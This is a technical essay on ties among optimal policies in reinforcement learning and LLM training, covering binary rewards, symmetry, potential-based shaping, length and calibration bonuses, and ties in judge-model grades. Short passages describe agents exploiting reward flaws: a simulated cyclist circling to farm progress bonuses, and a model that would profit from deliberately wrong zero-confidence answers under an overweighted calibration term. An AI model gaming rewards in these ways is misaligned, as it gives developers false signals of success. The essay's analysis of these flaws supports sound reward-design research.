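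The effect on scores can be large. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 4,326 factual questions. They had it answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered its accuracy, which is its score under binary scoring, from 49% to 42%. But when they deducted 1 point for each error, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from about 44% to 14%.

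This experiment concerns evaluation, not training rewards. The 2025 paper examines ten benchmarks, nine of which use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores still affect models because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms.

Some developers make failures tie on purpose. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a search agent that gets 1 if its answer exactly matches the correct one, 0 if it does not, and −1 if the response has the wrong format. The paper rejects partial credit because it could encourage hedged answers that only partly overlap with the correct one. But a correctly formatted "I don't know" also gets 0, the same as a correctly formatted wrong answer.

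### Which rewards developers use

Binary success rewards are now standard in training for tasks that a program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls rewards from rules or verifiers the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever they can, because a program gives the same score every time at almost no cost and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

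*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a stage of training that used "binary outcome rewards" for maths, science, code and reasoning with tools. Some of these rewards came from judge models, so a binary reward is not always the output of a fixed rule. To train the model as an agent, Z.ai built more than 10,000 verifiable environments from software engineering and terminal tasks, and generated search tasks that required several steps of reasoning.

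But some verifiable rewards are graded rather than binary. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) lists exact-match answers and programs run in a sandbox alongside graded measures, such as a score for how well a system ranks search results. Two correct programs tie under a pass/fail test, but two good rankings can get different scores.

Developers also combine success rewards with other signals, which may break some ties and leave others. After reasoning and agent training, the GLM-5 team added a stage that used rules, learned reward models and language-model judges, along with answers written by human experts as examples of style. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may want to reward style, consistency and length as well as correctness, and that a judge model can score answers to open-ended tasks against a list of criteria. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026)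 describes the ideal reward for agents that operate a computer through its screen as a success signal at the end plus a bonus for progress along the way.

The last stage of training may not use a reward at all. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek first trained separate specialists, using reinforcement learning and other methods, and then trained a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. If the model could represent any distribution, this objective would have exactly one optimum, a weighted geometric average of the specialists' distributions. The final stage therefore adds no ties, but it passes on any preferences the specialists learned among tied answers.

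A developer who wants to apply a theorem to a finished model has to list every signal used in training, including any that came after the success reward.

### Counting ties in a particular task

For an environment small enough to write down as an MDP, the developer can count the ties exactly.

1. Compute the optimal value of every action in every state, with exact fractions if possible so that rounding neither hides ties nor creates them.
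2. List the optimal actions in each state, and merge any that have the same effects and the same reward. Multiply the sizes of the lists to get the number of optimal deterministic policies.
3. If the agent has a fixed start, follow only the optimal actions from there and count the routes, as in the table above.
4. To find the codimension for rewards on states, pick one optimal policy π. Let P(π) be the matrix of its transition probabilities, with one row for each state. For each state s with another optimal action a, take the row for s in P(π), subtract the row of transition probabilities for a, and multiply the result by (I − γP(π))⁻¹, the matrix that turns rewards into values. The codimension is the rank of the matrix formed by all these rows, meaning the number of them that are independent.

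For the grid with the goal in the corner, the last step gives 16 independent rows. With the goal in the centre, it gives 16 rows, of which 14 are independent. If the reward instead has a separate entry for each state and action, no rank calculation is needed, because each extra optimal action removes one dimension, as in the previous section. With the goal in the corner, there are then 19 equations, 16 from the tied cells and 3 from the duplicate actions at the goal.

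Two different outputs with the maximum score prove a tie, so a developer doesn't have to list every output of a language model, which would be impossible. The developer can take a passing answer, change something the checker should ignore, and score it again. For code, the change might be renaming a variable, adding a pointless step or writing an extra file. Such edits can reveal ties that random sampling would miss, since sampling mostly finds outputs the current model is likely to write.

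Sampling is better for estimating how varied the model's passing answers are. The developer first groups the answers by the differences that matter, such as which files a patch changes. The share of passing samples that are alone in their group then estimates the probability that the next passing sample will belong to a new group. This is Turing's estimator for unseen events, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses to study facts that appear only once in training data. If 12 of 100 passing patches are alone in their groups, the next passing patch has roughly a 12% chance of changing a set of files not yet seen.

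Even if all the passing samples fall into one group, an output that the model rarely produces may still tie with them. If 300 independent passing samples all fall into the same group, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the model's passing outputs fall outside it. But this bound applies only to the model that produced the samples, and further training can make a rare output common without changing the reward.

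To check for ties at the lowest score, the developer can submit a blank response, an "I don't know" and a plausible wrong answer to the same question. If all three get the same score, the reward gives the model no incentive to admit that it is unsure.

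## Symmetric environments: when symmetry forces a tie

If an environment is symmetric, a developer can sometimes prove that a reward has a tie without calculating any values. A symmetry of an MDP is a relabelling of its states and actions that leaves the dynamics unchanged. For example, an empty square grid has the same dynamics after a quarter turn clockwise, as long as "up" becomes "right", "right" becomes "down", and so on.

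Whether the relabelling also leaves the reward unchanged is a separate question. Some definitions require both, including the one in *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020). But the task usually fixes the dynamics while the developer chooses the reward, so it helps to check them one at a time. (Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking need symmetry in the dynamics but not in the reward.)

### A test for forced ties

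Write φ(s) for the state that takes the place of s after the relabelling, and φ(a) for the action that takes the place of a. The two conditions, for all states and actions, are:

- Dynamics unchanged: P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)
- Reward unchanged: R(φ(s)) = R(s)

Suppose a relabelling of states and actions preserves both the transition probabilities and the rewards. If it leaves a state in place but maps one action there to another, the two actions have the same optimal value in that state.

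To prove this, take any policy and relabel it so that in φ(s) the agent takes the image of the action it took in s. Every path from s then has an image that starts at φ(s), with the same probability and the same rewards. The relabelled policy has the same value at φ(s) as the original has at s, so the optimal value V* of φ(s) is at least that of s. The same argument with the inverse of φ gives the reverse inequality, so V*(φ(s)) = V*(s).

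Now compare actions. Taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards is worth

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′).

Each term equals the corresponding term for taking φ(a) in φ(s), so Q*(φ(s), φ(a)) = Q*(s, a). When φ(s) = s, this gives Q*(s, φ(a)) = Q*(s, a), which is the result. *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) proves the equality of values in a more general setting, by induction on the number of steps left.

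The reward has a tie for best only if a is optimal in s and the two actions are not just duplicates.

If the symmetry maps a state to a different state, the two states have equal values, but the symmetry doesn't force a tie between actions at either one. Suppose the goal is the middle square of a five-square corridor, and the agent stays there once it arrives, collecting a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the squares have values 8.1, 9, 10, 9 and 8.1. Reflection swaps the two end squares, which have equal values, but stepping inwards is the only optimal action at each end.

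The test can prove that a tie exists but can't rule one out. The 5 by 5 grid with its goal in the corner has only one nontrivial symmetry, the reflection in the diagonal from start to goal. The reflection swaps "right" with "down" and fixes four cells outside the goal, so it explains only four of the 16 cells with two optimal moves. Symmetries can also be hard to spot. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (Joosten, 2022) describes "hidden" symmetries that become accessible only after the MDP is rewritten in an equivalent form.

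### A maze with two equal prizes

A T-shaped maze has four squares: the foot of the stem, the junction, and the ends of the left and right arms. An agent that reaches the end of an arm stays there and collects a reward of 1 per step. Reflecting the maze left to right swaps the two arms but leaves the junction, the dynamics and the reward unchanged. Going left from the junction therefore ties with going right, and each is worth 9 when γ = 0.9.

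If the right-hand prize is 1.01, the dynamics are still symmetric but the reward is not. Going right is now worth 9.09 and is the only optimal choice. Unequal slip probabilities in the two arms would also break the tie, as in the slippery maze.

A symmetric reward doesn't have to produce a tie for the best action, either. With the prizes back at 1, we can add a prize of 2 per step at the foot of the stem, where the agent can stay by walking into a wall. Left and right still have equal values at the junction, but going down is worth 18, twice as much as either.

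### Noughts and crosses has two kinds of tie

Four rotations (including the one by zero degrees) and four reflections leave the empty noughts-and-crosses board unchanged. These eight symmetries divide the nine opening moves into three classes: the four corners, the four edges and the centre.

For the player who moves first, the opponent is part of the environment. Suppose the opponent plays perfectly and chooses uniformly at random among its best replies, so that its play is as symmetric as the board. The test then shows that the four corner openings have equal values, and so do the four edge openings. It doesn't show that a corner ties with the centre.

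Yet all nine openings do tie under the usual scoring of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Perfect play leads to a draw from every opening, so all nine score 0 and are optimal. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, call zero-sum games with these three outcomes "chess-like".

The tie between the three classes comes from coarse scoring, and a finer score can remove it without breaking any symmetry. Suppose a player who finishes with the centre square gains an extra 0.01 at the opponent's expense. An agent that opens in the centre can secure 0.01. If it opens anywhere else, a perfect opponent takes the centre and still draws, leaving the agent with −0.01. The centre is therefore the only optimal first move, although the scoring still treats all four corners alike and all four edges alike.

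Coarse scoring can also create ties without symmetry. Suppose the opponent always takes the first free square in reading order. No nontrivial rotation or reflection of the board preserves this strategy. But the agent can still win on its third move from any of the nine openings, so all nine are optimal.

### How many rewards respect a symmetry

A reward on states respects a set of symmetries if it gives the same number to any two states that one of the symmetries can exchange. Such a reward assigns one number to each class of interchangeable states, and these numbers can be chosen freely, so the rewards form a subspace whose dimension is the number of classes. For a 3 by 3 grid with all eight symmetries, this subspace has dimension three within the nine-dimensional space of rewards, so a reward must satisfy six independent equations to be in it.

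If any class contains more than one state, this subspace has no volume, so a reward drawn from a continuous distribution breaks the symmetry with probability 1.

An asymmetric reward can still produce a tie. If each arm of the T-shaped maze is two squares long, the maze has six squares in four classes. A symmetric reward must satisfy two equations, one for the inner squares and one for the ends, but a tie at the junction requires only one. For example, the left arm could give 0 at its inner square and 1 per step at its end, while the right arm gives 0.45 and 0.95. The left arm is then worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the right arm is worth 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 9.5 = 8.1.

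A developer who wants to treat equivalent outcomes equally chooses a symmetric reward on purpose. Suppose a hospital robot can bring supplies to either of two identical wards, equally far away and equally in need. The natural choice is to reward the two deliveries equally. A random reward would almost never do so, but that is no reason to change it. Adding 0.01 to the reward for one ward would remove the tie, but the robot would then always favour that ward.

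However, an equal reward doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The robot acts optimally whether it always goes to the first ward, always goes to the second or tosses a coin. To ensure that both wards get their share, the developer has to make the reward depend on past deliveries or control how the robot breaks ties.

### When two agents settle a tie differently

A single agent gets the maximum reward however it breaks a tie, but two agents that have to cooperate can lose almost all of the reward if they break the tie differently.

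*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Swapping two of the nine levers for both players changes neither the dynamics nor the reward, so there are nine equally good conventions, one for each of these levers.

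In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, and the pair can settle on any of the nine levers. Agents from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same lever, so they match with probability 1/9, for an expected reward of about 0.11. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains that both agents can pick out the tenth lever because it has no symmetric counterpart, so choosing it would give them 0.9.

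Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains an agent with a copy of itself whose states and actions are relabelled by a random symmetry. An agent that always chooses the same 1-point lever then earns 1/9 on average, while one that chooses the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9. Across 30 random seeds, agents trained with other-play chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with new partners. Agents trained with self-play earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

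The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. Permuting the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with separately trained ones. With other-play, the averages were 23.93 and 15.32. Adding an extra training task to other-play raised the average with separately trained partners to 22.07. A reward based only on scores with training partners hardly distinguishes these agents.

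Other-play removes only conventions that depend on the symmetries it uses. One Hanabi agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same under any permutation of the colours.

### Recent work on unfamiliar partners

The developer also has to list the symmetries before using other-play. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues avoid this in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) by giving agents a bonus for acting randomly. They prove that, in an idealised version of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects every symmetry. After training, they have each agent always take its most probable action. In Hanabi, these agents scored higher with separately trained partners than agents trained with earlier specialised methods did.

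But all runs can agree on a poor policy, as Forkel and colleagues show in a toy game and in a game called Yokai. In the lever game, for example, a large bonus for randomness makes agents choose almost at random. With such a partner, a 1-point lever is worth about 0.1 and the 0.9 lever about 0.09, so agents lean towards the nine 1-point levers, even though they can't coordinate on them.

If all the options are equivalent, there is no odd one out to choose. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to choose the same card out of five equivalent ones. Self-play agents succeeded with their training partners but did no better than chance with new partners, and other-play agents did no better than chance with either. When each agent could see which card its partner was attending to, and was trained to direct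 its own attention to the same card, agents matched new partners 82% of the time. The five cards were still tied under the reward, but the agents could break the tie together during the game.

Language models can also get conventions from the wording of the task. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, guesses which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, each worth 10 points if both players use it. Without a shared convention, the best option is to remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points.

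In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice chose "on means cat", while GPT-5.2 as Bob called "on means dog" the natural convention. Even two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast playing together averaged −0.75 points. Instructing the players to avoid arbitrary conventions raised their average to exactly 5. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, so newer models are not reliably better.

In a ten-round version of the game, players could work out a convention as they went along. The instruction lowered Grok's average in this version from 95.8 to 50, because Grok kept paying to reveal the answer. Hayler and colleagues expect the same problem with off-belief learning. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes this method as first training agents to interpret a partner's past actions only literally.

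They also tested a lever game in which one lever had the single highest reward, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward. Making the optimum unique therefore doesn't ensure coordination if some agents follow the labels instead of the reward.

### Merging symmetric states

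Symmetry can also make a problem smaller. In 2001, Zinkevich and Balch, in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, and Ravindran and Barto developed ways to use it. Ravindran and Barto's method merges each state-action pair with its images under the symmetries, solves the smaller MDP, and converts the solution back by dividing the probability of each merged action equally among the original actions. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the smaller model the quotient MDP. For the 5 by 5 grid with its goal in the corner, merging reduces 25 cells to 15.

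In the T-shaped maze, merging leaves a single arm, so the smaller model has no tie at the junction. Converting the solution back gives a policy that goes left or right with probability 1/2 each. A developer who checks only the merged model for ties would miss the one in the original maze. Merging also requires the reward to be symmetric. If the prizes were 1 and 1.01, a policy that divided its choices equally would go to the worse arm half the time.

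Hu and colleagues point out that merging does not help separately trained partners choose among symmetric conventions. In the lever game, a solution to the merged problem could have both players pull the same randomly chosen 1-point lever, but the players would have to communicate to know which one.

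## Shaped rewards: which bonuses remove ties and which leave them

A reward that is zero almost everywhere gives a learning agent little information about which moves are useful. On the 5 by 5 grid, an agent that starts by moving at random gets 0 for every move until it reaches the goal by chance. Developers therefore often add rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. For example, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training agents to plan trips with a reward that changes over five passes through the training data, starting as a sum of separate scores and ending as success or failure alone.

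A shaped reward can have many ties even when it is non-zero everywhere and so looks like a random draw from a continuous distribution. The reward in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) never falls below 0.01, but it depends only on how many words an explanation contains, how many of them are different, and whether there is any punctuation. Shuffling the words therefore doesn't change the score, and neither does replacing "raises" with "lowers" if neither word appears elsewhere in the explanation.

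### Why potential-based shaping preserves every tie

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a kind of bonus that never changes which policies are optimal. The developer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen (2016), in slides with the same title, gives a short proof. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, where E is the average over possible next states:

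Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the original reward plus the bonus, so Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. With a discount rate below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the new optimal action value. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The differences between those values therefore stay the same, and actions that tied before still tie.

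The discounted bonuses also add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and later terms cancel in the same way. In the geometric terms of the first section, shaping moves the reward vector parallel to every tie hyperplane, so its distance from each one stays the same however large the bonuses are.

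### The shaped grid

Suppose each cell's potential is minus its distance from the goal, and γ = 0.9. The start is eight steps away, so the first step towards the goal earns 0.9 × (−7) + 8 = 1.7. The table compares the moves available at the start. Each move's value is calculated as if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

| Move from the start | Reward before shaping | Reward after shaping | Value before shaping | Value after shaping |
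|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or down | 0 | 1.7 | 4.30 | 12.30 |
| Left or up, into a wall | 0 | 0.8 | 3.87 | 11.87 |

Both values rise by 8, so the gap between them is still 0.43 and the two good moves still tie. The gaps and ties in every other cell are also unchanged, so the grid still has its 65,536 optimal policies. But no move on the shaped grid has a reward of zero. Steps towards the goal earn between 1.0 and 1.7, steps into a wall between 0.1 and 0.8, and steps away between −0.8 and −0.2, while staying at the goal still earns 1. If the developer drew the 25 potentials at random, the rewards would look arbitrary, but all the ties would remain.

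Klassen also considers using the optimal value of each state as its potential. On the grid, this gives every optimal move a reward of 0 and every other move a negative reward, which makes learning easy because the agent only has to look one step ahead. Of the 100 cell-move pairs, 44 have a reward of 0. The original reward was 0 in 24 of the 25 cells, and the distance-based version was 0 nowhere. All three rewards have the same optimal policies, so a developer checking for ties has to compare the values of the actions instead of counting zeros.

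Shaping does change how the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping rewards but takes its initial value estimates from the potential. Ng and colleagues report that good potentials can shorten learning substantially.

Two mistakes can make a bonus only look potential-based:

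- **Leaving out the discount.** The bonus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the correct one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so the agent gets a real extra reward for being in states with a high potential.
- **Giving final states different potentials.** Suppose an episode in the T-shaped maze ends when the agent reaches either arm. If the left end has potential 1 and the right end has potential 0, going left becomes better by 0.9. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by requiring a potential of 0 in every terminal state.

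### Other bonuses can change the optimum

Giving a bonus for progress without a matching penalty for moving back is a well-known mistake. In Klassen's example, a cyclist loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal, with no discounting. If the developer adds 3 points for each step forward, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the cyclist can collect unlimited points by going back and forth forever. If the bonus comes from a potential, the step back loses an extra 3 points, and the round trip loses 2 points in total, as it did originally. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away, circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

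Ng and colleagues prove that any bonus that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the environment. Skalse and Abate show that, in a known environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that preserve each action's expected reward. None of these changes can break a tie, because breaking a tie changes the ranking. A developer who adds a tie-breaking bonus therefore needs another way to ensure that it reorders only policies that were already tied.

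### Step costs and length penalties

A step penalty makes shorter routes to the goal earn more than longer ones. In the undiscounted grid, every route to the goal earned 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, a route of 8 steps earns 0.92 and a route of 10 steps earns 0.90. The 70 shortest routes still tie because they have the same length.

The step penalty removes ties only if it stops when the agent reaches the goal. In the discounted grid, where the agent stays at the goal forever, a penalty of 0.01 at every step, including those at the goal, is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of 0.1, so it changes no comparisons.

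A step cost can also be too large. Suppose the agent in the undiscounted grid may quit at any time for a reward of 0. If the step cost is above 0.125, the total over the eight steps from the start to the goal exceeds the goal reward, so quitting at once becomes the only optimal choice.

Length penalties for language models work in a similar way, but many apply only to long responses. *Magistral* (2025) describes a penalty that is 0 until the response nears the maximum length and then grows to 0.1. Two correct answers that are too short to be penalized still tie, even if one is twice as long as the other. *MAGE* (2026) uses a penalty that starts at half the maximum length and grows to 1.

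### Rewarding a single language

DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to stop the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero from mixing languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines this reward as the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language, so reasoning with 80% of its words in that language gets a reward of 0.8.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The language of the model's reasoning stayed consistent throughout training with the reward, but became less consistent without it. The reward left performance on a maths benchmark comparable and slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark, though DeepSeek only plots the drop and gives no number. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people find the output more readable.

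Mistral gave a smaller bonus of 0.1 to a response if a classifier found that the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. It also translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. Mistral reports that the model then rarely switched languages and maintained its performance on reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek's coding results might have fallen because mixed-language reasoning was slightly more accurate, in which case the two styles never tied and the bonus outweighed a real advantage. But the bonus might instead have made training less effective without changing which policies were best, so a drop in performance after adding a bonus doesn't prove that the optimum changed. *DLER* (2025) gives an example of less effective training. One way of training a 7-billion-parameter model to write shorter answers lowered its accuracy on a maths benchmark, but an improved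 recipe that still included a length penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy while using fewer tokens.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Suppose a model has to state its confidence along with its answer. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, all levels of confidence tie. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) breaks this tie by subtracting the Brier score from the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not).

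For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

Expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, and it is then p². With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating certainty gives 0.20. Since p² rises with p, the best answer is still the one most likely to be correct. The calibration term therefore breaks the tie between confidence levels, but two answers that are equally likely to be correct still tie.

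Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this term. Calibration error measures the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training task | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with calibration term | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, with calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
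| Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The gain came with almost no loss of accuracy, but responses on HotpotQA grew from 92 to 249 tokens, mostly because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. When the model was tested without that analysis, responses shrank to 113 tokens and the calibration error was still only 0.09.

If the developer multiplies the calibration term (the Brier score) by w, an honest model's expected reward becomes (1 − w)p + wp². This always rises with p when w is at most 1, so Damani and colleagues' weight of 1 is the largest safe choice. With w = 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.12, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0.

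Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic score can make wrong answers optimal because its penalties have no limit. If the developer adds this score to the correctness reward with weight 1, using natural logarithms, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Without a reward for correctness, an answer the model knows is wrong ties with one it knows is right, even under the Brier score, because the model can predict both outcomes perfectly.

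### How large a tie-breaking bonus can be

In a finite MDP, let g be the gap in value between the optimal policies and the best suboptimal deterministic policy, and suppose the total discounted bonus is always between 0 and B. If B is less than g, every policy that is optimal with the bonus was already optimal without it. A policy that fell short by at least g can gain at most B, so it still falls short of the original best value, which the old optimal policies still reach.

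On the discounted grid, the smallest gap from any starting cell is 0.43, the return lost by wasting one step at the start. A bonus of at most b per step adds up to at most 10b, so any b below 0.043 is safe. For example, adding 0.01 whenever the agent chooses "right" reduces the 65,536 optimal policies to one, which goes right until it reaches the right-hand column and then down. A developer who only wants to protect something fragile in the centre can subtract 0.01 there instead, which leaves the 34 shortest routes that avoid the centre tied for optimal.

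For language models, developers can first check whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The next table shows the result for four published rewards, including *TRACE* (2026) and *OmniSapiens* (2026), which also score structure or format. The results assume that TRACE's structure scores lie between 0 and 1, that MAGE deducts its 0.5-point penalty for invalid actions only once, and that OmniSapiens's length penalty runs from 0 to −1 before scaling. For Magistral, the table compares only correctly formatted answers.

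| Reward | Gain from success over failure | Largest combined effect of other terms | Does success always score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| MAGE | 20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| TRACE | 2 | Just under 2 | Yes, but sometimes only just |
| OmniSapiens (classification) | 0.8 | 0.95 | No |

OmniSapiens's reward would give 0.25 to a correct answer in the right format with the full length penalty, and 0.20 to a wrong answer in the right format with no penalty. A correct answer in the wrong format with the full penalty would score only 0.05.

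This check is enough for a model that can always produce a correct answer in the preferred style. Most models sometimes fail, and using the preferred style may lower their chance of success, in which case even a small bonus can affect the choice. Magistral's language bonus of 0.1 is equivalent to an 11-percentage-point increase in the chance of a correct answer, because 0.1/0.9 is about 0.11. If reasoning in a mixture of languages raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, the model would still get a higher expected reward by using one language. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the bonus below 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The bonus therefore has to be compared with the smallest loss of accuracy that the developer wants to rule out, since a bonus of any size can outweigh a small enough loss.

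The same trade-off can reduce how much a model says. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward only for avoiding unsupported statements. Long and short answers could tie under such a reward if the model never made mistakes, but when a model sometimes makes them, each extra sentence risks lowering the reward. Within a few training steps, responses became much shorter, and the researchers had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

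## Learned and discretized rewards: exact ties, near ties and rounding

Developers often want to reward qualities that a program can't check against a known answer, such as the clarity of medical advice. They usually get a score in one of three ways:

- A reward model, which they train on pairs of answers with a known preference, outputs a real number.
- A judge model, usually a general-purpose language model, reads the answer and writes a whole-number grade, such as 7 out of 10.
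- A judge model checks the answer against each item in a rubric, and a program adds up the points.

In exact arithmetic, two different answers almost never get the same score from a reward model. Grades and rubric totals tie often.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small linear head. The head takes the model's final hidden state h, a list of numbers that encodes the text, and computes its inner product with a list of weights w. Two answers with hidden states h and h′ therefore tie only if w·(h − h′) = 0, which is the hyperplane equation from the first section with weights in place of rewards. The weights are trained rather than drawn at random, but nothing in training pushes them exactly onto a hyperplane. The exceptions are answers that become identical before they reach the model. If the software cuts texts off after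 4,096 tokens, two answers that differ only after that point get the same score.

### Grades from a judge model

A judge model assigns a probability to every possible grade, and a developer can turn those probabilities into a single grade in several ways. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares some of these methods on 2,985 pairs of answers with a known preference. The judge graded each answer separately, without writing out its reasoning first. The table shows the share of pairs that tied.

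| Grade used | GPT-4o, 9 points | GPT-4o, 99 points | Llama-3.1-8B, 9 points | Llama-3.1-8B, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade | 17% | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| Median | 17% | 9% | 29% | 11% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole grade | 16% | 3% | 26% | 7% |

GPT-4o's most likely grades tied slightly more often when eleven times as many grades were available. A finer scale reduces ties only if the grades spread out over it, as the rounded means did.

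Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found an even more extreme case. GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, roughly as many as there are multiples of 5 in that range. It gave equal grades to 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied 16.1%. Landesberg counted at least two answers tied for the top grade on 99% of prompts, the kind of tie that matters for a uniqueness theorem.

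Most of these tied answers differ in quality. When GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on the 9-point scale, the unrounded mean was still higher for the better answer 72% of the time. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers at once and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs. Where separate grades had tied but the reference scores had not, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. But comparisons alone don't make a reward function, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

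Breaking more ties doesn't improve a judge's grading if it breaks them at random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 judge models to grade pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, using GPT-4's preferences as the standard. They report strict agreement, which requires a higher grade for the preferred answer, and lenient agreement, which also counts ties. The difference between them is the tie rate, which ranged from 43% to 69% on a 5-point scale and from 23% to 48% on a 10-point scale. The following figures for two of the judges are based on strict agreement and the tie rates on both scales.

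| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tied | Other answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 5 points | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 10 points | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 5 points | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 10 points | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

For Llama, the finer scale removed ties on 15.4% of pairs. Correct orderings rose by a net 11.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.3. For InternLM, it reduced ties by 35.2 points, but correct orderings rose by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8, which is no better than breaking the ties at random.

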